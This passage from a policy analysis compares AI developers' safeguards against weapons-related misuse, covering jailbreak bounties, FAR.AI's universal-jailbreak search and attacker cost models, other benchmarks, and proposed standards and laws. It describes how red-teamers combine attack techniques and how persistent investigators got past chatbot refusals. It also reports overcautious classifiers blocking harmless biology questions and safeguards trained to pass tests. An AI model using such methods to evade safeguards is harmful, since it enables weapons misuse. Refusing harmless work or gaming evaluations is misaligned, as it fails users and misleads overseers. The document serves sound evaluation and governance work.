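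Researchers also take a legal risk, because searching for jailbreaks usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws in good faith, but this promise may not cover jailbreaks, which companies often exclude from their programmes for reporting flaws.

The secrecy agreements are the most disputed part of the CBRN bounties. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for public safety. They attribute Anthropic's less restrictive cyber programme to outside pressure, noting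 that it opened only after the government had acted against Fable 5.

Another explanation is that secrecy is easier to justify for biological and chemical weapons. A technique that no longer works on one model may still work on another, and nobody can withdraw weapons instructions once they are public. That would justify keeping prompts and answers secret, but not a permanent ban on saying that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but be allowed to tell governments and other affected developers at once, and to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

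Poor reporting channels can also make a jailbreak more severe. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret scores 0 for discoverability on the CJS scale, but it gets the full score if the researcher gives up on the company and posts it online. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell one on the black market, but its open programme for cyber jailbreaks pays nothing.

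### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle reports for all developers. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from three companies. The clearinghouse would check who the researcher is, rate the jailbreak on a common scale with help from outside experts, and tell all three companies and the relevant government agencies at the same time. The companies would have a limited period to fix it. Afterwards, the researcher could publish an account and collect a reward jointly funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would add the case to public statistics on how often each model fails and how quickly its developer responds.

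The model for a jailbreak clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988. It keeps each flaw confidential while they prepare a fix, then publishes a notice, so no company can suppress the finding indefinitely. A jailbreak clearinghouse would be riskier to run because it would hold working attacks on many of the most capable models at once. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want to break in, so it would need very strong security and might do better to delete the full prompts once the companies had fixed the problem.

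CNAS would have the government collect reports and assess severity. That would give the information to officials who can act on it, though researchers abroad might hesitate to report to a US agency. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to let it test the safeguards built in response.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and three other universities released a first working version of FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that provides an independent route for reporting AI vulnerabilities. It sends reports into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The project is at an early stage, and developers can choose whether to respond.

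## How do the safeguards of different developers compare?

For now, anyone comparing developers' safeguards has to rely on the figures companies release about themselves and on outside tests that attack several companies' models in the same way. A clearinghouse could one day publish how often each company's safeguards fail.

### Why developers' own figures don't line up

OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate on adversarial biology prompts, while Anthropic reports a count of vulnerabilities in its probe-based system. Both figures describe safeguards against weapons requests, but neither can be converted into the other because the tests differed. OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers, on prompts prepared in advance, whereas Anthropic tested the model and classifiers together, against people who could change their approach after every block.

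The companies also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic's bounty programme set the threshold at half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, and another company could choose a different one. Fable 5's classifier blocks dual-use virology on purpose, so an answer that Anthropic would count as a failure might be acceptable under a rival's policy. Refusal rates on live traffic also depend on the customers. A company that sells mainly to programmers will see few biology flags, however strict its biology classifier is.

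Developers can choose which tests to report, too. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, developers and testers had used only 12 of them on leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit FAR.AI, companies usually compare a new model with their own previous one. That shows whether a company has improved, but not how it compares with its competitors.

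### The AI Security Leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI used the same prompts to attack flagship models from four companies: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team sent the prompts through each company's programming interface, so either the classifiers or the model's own refusals could stop them.

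The prompts covered 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that state no purpose but should have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. The team generated most of the goals with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with published weights, and had outside experts review the technical half. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where some requests could also come from industry.

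FAR.AI made its attacks by combining 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. It assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Running all of them on every goal would have cost too much, so the team first tried each combination on eight goals per domain. It dropped those that worked on fewer than half, tested the rest on 24 more goals, and ran those that still remained on all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's goals counted as a universal jailbreak. An answer counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

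| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. When the team asked each question ten times in plain words, without a jailbreak, Grok gave a harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 360 goals. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one goal each, and Fable 5 for none.

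Biology was the exception, as the random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models. The announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every domain is therefore wrong. Under the paper's definition, a universal jailbreak only has to work in one domain, and $58 is the average cost of finding one.

However, the zero for biology may be partly due to grading errors. When FAR.AI compared its automatic grader with human judgements on 600 answers, the grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of every biology jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 goals would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses are probably less evenly spread, since the same method found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the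 previous version. Still, the grader's errors make all the counts more likely to be too low than too high.

FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so a service that refused everything would have had a perfect result. Fable 5 came close to doing that in biology. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Fable 5 handed over to a weaker model when he asked how sake is fermented. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, so the result doesn't show how well the narrower classifier resists attacks. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 a smaller safety margin than Fable 5, which suggests that a developer can withstand these attacks without blocking harmless questions like Gleave's.

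### What the dollar figures mean

The averages of $58 and $278 are what FAR.AI spent on its random search of a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, that implies about $3,700 for 63 jailbreaks. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variants of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a thrifty attacker who tests one combination at a time and stops at the first that works:

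cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × allowance for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it if it fails on more than half. The attacker then tests the remaining combinations on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. If one combination in ten survives the first check, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. If one in 40 passes both checks, finding one takes about 700 attempts, or $70 at ten cents each. Near-duplicates raise the cost, because an attacker is less likely to find one of ten variants of the same weakness than one of ten separate weaknesses. If they double the cost, the estimate is $140.

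On this cost model, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology. The statement that both models broke for under $300 is therefore true of the averages but not of Gemini's modelled costs. The choice of method can also reverse the order of the domains. In the announcement, Grok's cyber safeguards are the cheapest of all to break, at $24, but by modelled cost, cyber is Grok's most expensive domain after biology. Under every setting the team tried, Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini, with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far above both.

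The $14,200 figure for the two strongest models is a lower limit. When a test of 1,000 random combinations finds no universal jailbreak, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. FAR.AI converted that rate into the cost of a search. The resulting estimate is the same in all 12 cases where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it reflects how far FAR.AI looked and can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with a better method might pay less. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that with enough effort, people can still find a universal jailbreak for every one of these models.

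These costs include only what the companies charge for using their models, not the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit like FAR.AI's, or the cost of replacing banned accounts. The omissions hardly matter for comparing safeguards, but they mean that $58 is not the price of a chemical weapon recipe. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

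Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. As the paper defines it, a developer's safeguards should be good enough that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed attack techniques reliably gets detailed help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. The announcement calls the standard a floor "built entirely from defenses that peer developers already run in production", which sounds more like a list of required safeguards.

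The two descriptions are consistent if the attacks are the test and the existing defenses are the reason the standard is set at its current level. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks using types of safeguards that their developers have described publicly, so FAR.AI can argue that any large developer could do the same without new research. The paper recommends ways to pass, including classifiers on inputs and outputs, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but a developer that passed with refusal training alone would still meet the standard.

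Failing the standard is more informative than passing it, because a model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already stop, while one that passes has withstood only fixed prompts. FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies. Those attacks work better against strong safeguards but cost much more to run on this scale. The standard also sets no limit on false positives, so a developer could pass by blocking whole subjects. Biologists would have reason to object, since they have already had to work with a safeguard of that kind.

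FAR.AI left models with published weights out of the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair way to include them. These models would probably do very badly. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, and that a public jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. Gleave says that no leading model of this kind has taken his team more than a few hours to break.

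### The developers' replies and later models

Google DeepMind's head of safety, Rohin Shah, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. He is right, and a count of 231 jailbreaks doesn't measure how much any of them would help an attacker. Timm and colleagues cite one study in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, though a more recent study found almost no loss in leading models. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the findings reflected the company's sustained investment in safeguards.

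All four companies have released newer models since then. Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, keeps more recent scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the probability that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

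Google's model still does worse than OpenAI's. Attacks succeed against it about four times as often as against GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry, and about twice as often in biology. The percentages are small, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success in chemistry against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. One success is much less than a universal jailbreak, though, so these scores don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros for OpenAI's earlier models.

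The evidence about SpaceXAI is more limited. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, ranks Grok 4.7 third, behind two Claude models. This may mean SpaceXAI has improved its safeguards since Grok 4.5, but the ranking covers security in general and doesn't score weapons requests separately.

### Do the rankings hold against persistent attackers?

A ranking of models based on single prompts may not hold when an attacker argues with the model. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast rose by more than 54 percentage points in the longer conversations, while three Amazon models became harder to attack. Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains when models look vulnerable,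 but that doesn't explain why the order changed.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. They asked for help with violent acts and with sabotage of essential services. Every chatbot refused at first, but the investigators kept trying by hand. In under 12 hours on each service, they obtained information that the office judged usable for planning an attack, such as targets and methods.

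These tests show that a company can rank first for its safeguards against weapons of mass destruction and still fail on more conventional violence, which far more people are capable of. They don't show that Anthropic's or OpenAI's biology or chemistry safeguards would fail as easily, because the requests were largely outside the narrow weapons domains that the two companies' strictest classifiers cover, and the tests took place before the release of Fable 5.

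### Tests that include harmless requests

Three other organisations have built comparisons whose scoring criteria differ from FAR.AI's. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests biology requests without jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft test from MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks. The newest comparison is the Safety Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced on December 1 in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

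| Test | What it measures | Models | Do harmless requests count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard | Number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one | Four flagship models, plus some earlier versions | No |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, weapons safeguards | Chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds | 54 | Not in the scores above |
| BioTIER | Refusals of dangerous biology requests and answers to harmless ones | 52 | Yes |
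| MLCommons draft | Drop in the share of safe answers when testers add jailbreaks | Unnamed models with published weights | No |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Refusals of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and answers to harmless ones | 56 | Yes |

For BioTIER, 15 experts wrote 542 prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, refuse another 149 for anyone but verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144. The models' refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Nearly all the models answered nearly all of the harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 75%. The strictest models answered somewhat fewer harmless prompts. Most of the harmless prompts they refused were closely related to the dangerous material, which SecureBio takes as a sign that defining the boundary better could fix much of the problem.

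The results of RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, are less reassuring. Nine models reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, but the share of harmless prompts they refused ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The benchmark covers protein design, where harmless and hazardous work look more alike than in general biology, so a model could do well on BioTIER and still refuse too many harmless requests to be useful to a protein engineer.

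The MLCommons draft uses a measure called the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to ordinary prompts − share of safe answers under attack

The gap between a system's safety scores in normal use and under attack should be reported with the normal score. A system that gives safe answers 98% of the time normally and 80% under attack has a gap of 18 points. Another that falls from 60% to 50% has a gap of only 10 points, although it is less safe in both conditions. Goel and colleagues report both the gap and the normal score, and suggest that companies set a maximum gap for each hazard before they release a system, though a system that refused everything would have no gap. MLCommons withheld the names of the models, so its draft provides a method for comparing developers but does not yet compare them.

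Artificial Analysis gives each model one score that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and counts the refusals more heavily. If refusals counted twice as much, a model that refused everything would score 67%, while one that handled 90% of both kinds correctly would score 90%. Its index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and excludes subjects where the right answer depends on context. This makes its labels more reliable than those of many guard-model benchmarks, but it also excludes the dual-use requests that cause most disputes over classifiers, because the right answer to those depends on context.

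These scores also go out of date quickly. During the three months SecureBio spent finishing its study, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing fewer of the dangerous prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing more, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed.

### How much of the difference comes from classifiers?

In most of these tests, the tester can see whether a service produces harmful text, but not whether a classifier or the model's own training stopped it. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks at the interface, where the service rejects the request. FAR.AI sent each service plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, and published the share that the service blocked before the model wrote anything. Fable 5 blocked 100% in every domain. The table gives the other models' averages over both halves of the goals, next to the modelled cost of a universal jailbreak.

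| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini, cost | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 90% | 99% | None found | 82% | None found |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | $581 | 0% | $206 |
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | $307 | 39% | $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | $393 | 6% | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | $316 | 0% | $164 |

Gemini and Grok each blocked most requests in only one domain, which was also the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak. Both companies evidently know how to build such a safeguard but had not extended it to the other domains. According to Gleave, this is because every developer began with biology and a safeguard takes about a year of revision to become robust. He adds that biology has a clearer boundary than chemistry. The names of chemical weapons are public, so the sensitive knowledge is about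 manufacturing, and much of that is ordinary industrial chemistry.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an exception to the pattern. Its service blocked almost no chemistry requests at the interface, yet no universal chemistry jailbreak was found. Either OpenAI's refusal training withstood the attacks, or its probes and output classifiers stopped the answers at a later stage, which these figures don't cover. Blocking requests at the interface doesn't guarantee protection either. Grok 4.5 blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was still its easiest domain to break, perhaps because its classifier failed to detect the same requests when they were disguised.

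Comparing one model before and after a safeguard is added gives better evidence of the safeguard's effect than comparing models from different companies, because fewer other things change. SecureBio was testing Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google began blocking some biology requests at the interface. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, and the model answered as many harmless prompts as before. The new blocks account for the improvement, at least on plain requests.

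Weidener and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anthropic from less direct evidence. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high on Anthropic's service as elsewhere, although the margin of error runs from about 6 to 78. Because 99.8% of those refusals had the same reason code, the researchers attribute them to the service rather than to the models themselves. That is plausible, but a model trained to decline in a standard way could produce the same pattern.

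How models with published weights compare with commercial ones depends partly on how they are tested. Artificial Analysis runs models with published weights on its own computers without classifiers, as a malicious user would, but tests commercial models through their developers' services, so the difference in scores includes any effect of the developers' classifiers. On BioTIER, every model with published weights refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. SecureBio estimates that such models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones in capability.

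Developers could properly measure how much each layer contributes, because they can switch each one off. Sharma and colleagues did this for Anthropic's first prototype. The input classifier stopped most of the attacks that the model's own refusals had missed, and the output classifier stopped most of the rest. Gleave thinks that almost any well-built layer might catch 80% of attacks or more, but that different layers catch many of the same ones, so each added layer helps less than the one before.

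The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* would make such results easier to compare. The institute asks a developer to state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it expects, then list the safeguards, including measures that keep dangerous users out and measures that keep the protection working over time. The developer gathers evidence about the whole system or its separate parts, plans regular retests, and argues in writing that the evidence is sufficient. Outsiders should either collect some of the evidence or review it. The institute also offers a template of questions. If two companies filled it in, readers could at least see where their requirements and assumed attackers differ. However, the principles set no pass mark and let each developer write its own requirements.

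## Should there be a common standard, and what should it require?

Under the AI Security Institute's principles, each developer decides what its safeguards must achieve. A common standard would set some of those requirements for all developers. People who call for one may mean any of four things.

| What the standard fixes | Example | What each developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of hazardous content | A shared list of virology tasks that every service must block | How to detect them |
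| Tests and reporting | Every developer runs the same tests and publishes the results in the same form | How good the results need to be |
| A minimum level of performance | No easily found jailbreak may work reliably | How to reach that level |
| Training data or a classifier | Every service runs the same classifier for chemical weapons | What to add to it, and what to do after a flag |

Developers already largely agree on when a model needs safeguards. Every policy compared in the original 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* tied stronger protection to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' thresholds for biology are slight variations on one definition. But a capability threshold doesn't determine which texts a classifier should block once a model has crossed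 it, and company policies differ on that question. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

A reporting standard already exists for tests of what models can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological benchmarks, and 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used it to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that each contained useful details the others left out. STREAM covers dangerous capabilities, but readers also need to know how well the safeguards contain them.

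### GovAI's seven recommendations

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper's seven recommendations mostly concern tests and reporting.

| | Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with false-positive rates on harmless prompts | Developers choose their own tests, and a service can look safe by refusing everything |
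| 2 | Report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do | A jailbreak that ruins the model's answers is less dangerous than one that doesn't |
| 3 | Assess the safeguards of each major deployment, not just each model | One model can have different safeguards on different platforms |
| 4 | State how requirements tighten as the model gives more biological uplift within a capability tier | A model just inside a tier and one far above its lower limit may face the same requirements |
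| 5 | Report how new findings lead to a reassessment | Safeguards and attacks change after release |
| 6 | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science | Strict safeguards block legitimate biology |
| 7 | Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's restrictions | A vetted user can still misuse the model, or lose the account to a thief |

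The proposal to assess each deployment would change current practice the most. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards, so a single verdict on the model would be wrong for at least one group of users. A stronger example is that Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment left out its unprotected contractor platforms. A rule requiring Anthropic to list its deployments and give evidence for each might have exposed the gap months earlier, but only if the rule counted platforms closed to the public as "major" deployments.

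The GovAI team thinks developers could act on all seven recommendations now, but doesn't regard them as a complete method. Current tests mostly examine the model and its refusals, and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. The team therefore outlines a framework of questions about every layer of safeguards, and sketches how an evaluator could combine the answers into composite "safeguard levels". A deployment's level would show whether its safeguards are adequate against different kinds of attacker.

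Combining the answers into one level is difficult. Suppose an evaluator scores each layer from 0 to 4, and a service gets 4 for its classifiers, 3 for access controls and 0 for monitoring. The average of 2.3 obscures the lack of monitoring, but using the lowest score would give the service 0 despite its good classifiers and access controls. Neither number describes the service's protection against every attacker. A novice with one account may never get past the classifiers, while an organised group that spreads a project over 20 accounts would probably succeed, because only monitoring could connect the requests. It would therefore be more useful to give a level for each type of attacker, for instance "adequate against a novice, inadequate against an organised group".

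Europe may be the first to have official tests of this kind. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to monitor how AI could widen access to CBRN weapons. FAR.AI leads the consortium and GovAI is a member, according to SecureBio (2026), which is developing the biological tests.

### What the law already requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must assess: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Signatories must also adopt appropriate safeguards that are robust enough against attacks, including jailbreaking. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one example of a safeguard, along with others such as training the model to refuse.

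California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models, if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with CBRN weapons. A developer that promises a biology classifier in its framework could break the law by switching it off. But SB 53 doesn't specify which safeguards developers must promise, so it requires nothing more of a developer that promises only refusal training.

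| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use; companies choose whether to sign | Assess four major risks and adopt appropriate safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
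| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| NIST's guidance on misuse | Voluntary; second draft issued in January 2025 | Anticipate and measure misuse, manage it before release, and respond to it afterwards |

The New York details come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers, and the Illinois details come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its draft is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

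None of the five appears to require a classifier or to set a maximum error rate for one. A company could comply with a weak safeguard if it described the safeguard honestly and could defend it as appropriate. METR (2025) has published a sample safety framework that draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53, but warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. Audits like those in Illinois can show whether a company keeps its promises, but auditors need a separate standard to judge whether the promises are good enough.

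How much SB 53 achieves also depends on how California enforces it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

### Three bills and a hazard scale

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the news site Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

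| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who sets the safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or public use | The government, which can block a model that fails |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

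Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to a common minimum. Hashim considers it the strongest but points out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. Anthropic took less than 18 months to go from its first classifier design to one that used about a thirtieth of the computing. None of the bills has become law, but a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors will also have to decide what counts as an adequate safeguard.

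All three bills would let states keep stronger laws. Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law must replace state ones because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. This objection is most persuasive for tests and reporting. If four states each required a different biology benchmark, developers would pay for four sets of tests and readers would again be unable to compare the results. The objection is weaker for minimum performance, because a developer that meets the strictest state's minimum has usually met the others too.

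*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document from November, proposes that NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would have six months to publish them and would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to models and facilities, much as bank examiners work inside large financial institutions. Military AI would have to pass independent tests before use, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face penalties.

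The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. Both systems show that a government can match precautions to danger without designing each facility itself, but the comparison with AI is imperfect. An inspector can measure how much radioactive material a building holds or check that a laboratory's air filters work, but the danger of an AI model depends on what a skilled user can get from it, and the strength of its safeguards depends on attackers who keep changing their methods. The hazard levels would therefore need to be based on regular adversarial tests, and the agencies would have to agree on those tests first.

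### Reasons for a common standard

People who want to misuse a model can choose the service with the weakest safeguards. Timm and colleagues give this as a reason for their Minimal Standard, since a terrorist whom one company stops could try another company's model. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 100 hours to find on four services and one hour on a fifth. Raising the four to 200 hours wouldn't slow an attacker who knows about the fifth, but raising the fifth to 50 hours would make the jailbreak take 50 times as long to find. This assumes that the fifth model is capable enough to be useful to the attacker, so a minimum matters most for the strongest models and much less for a small one that can't give expert help.

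Careful developers also bear costs that their rivals avoid. The computing cost is now small, about 1% for Anthropic's latest published design on a large model, but losing customers may cost far more. When Fable 5 launched, biologists could switch to a competitor that answered their questions. A common minimum standard would reduce the advantage of being lax but not remove it, because a company could still attract customers by doing only the minimum.

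Small developers have a different problem, which is finding out whether a classifier works against skilled attackers. This costs much more than training one, which can be fairly cheap, as it was for HaloGuard. Anthropic had a model that would write harmful examples, specialists to help judge the answers, and hundreds of paid red-teamers. A start-up with a capable model may have none of these, and the general guard models it could download did badly on LatchBio's biology tasks. Shared tests and training data would help such a company more than a rule that only required it to do better.

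Governments need predictable grounds for acting, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. SecureBio contrasts the suspension with the release of an earlier Mythos model, when Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access so that they could repair their systems. It calls that release an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. With a published minimum standard, officials could point to the requirement a model had failed, and the developer would know what to fix. A severity scale helps officials judge a particular jailbreak, but they also need to know how many such failures to tolerate.

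People also disagree about whether companies can set that minimum themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, FAR.AI and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards. They argue that voluntary transparency reveals only what the companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. FAR.AI tests models professionally, so it would probably gain from mandatory testing. Still, its leaderboard supports the letter's main point, because Google and SpaceXAI had left most domains poorly protected while competitors withstood the same attacks.

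### Objections and replies

Developers may train their safeguards to pass the test rather than to stop misuse. This already happens with some guard models, which learn from the data that benchmarks draw on. Test organisations can make this harder. SecureBio, for example, keeps the solutions and scoring details of its private tests from developers, forbids them to train on any of its tests, reports only overall scores, and plants marker text that helps it detect leaks. But a developer that stores its traffic could still search its logs for the test prompts, and an overall score gives an honest developer little help in finding a fault. Testers would also need to replace questions regularly and use red-teamers who adapt to each system.

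Publishing a standard could show attackers what a classifier looks for and draw attention to methods that few people had considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers of disclosure so that the public doesn't receive everything an evaluator learns. Much of a standard can be public without obvious harm. Anthropic published its constitution for chemical weapons in 2025, and knowing that a classifier blocks help with nerve agents doesn't show anyone how to get past it. Test prompts, successful jailbreaks and the exact boundaries in virology are more sensitive, and a standards body could share them only with vetted evaluators.

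A detailed rule can also lock in a technique that soon becomes obsolete. If a legislature had required separate input and output classifiers in early 2025, developers might still be using a design that cost more to run and failed more often than the exchange classifiers that replaced it. The Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure the safeguards' resilience. The usual solution is to regulate the result and leave the method open, as the Minimal Standard does. The required result can also become outdated as attacks improve, so the standard would need a fixed schedule for review. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

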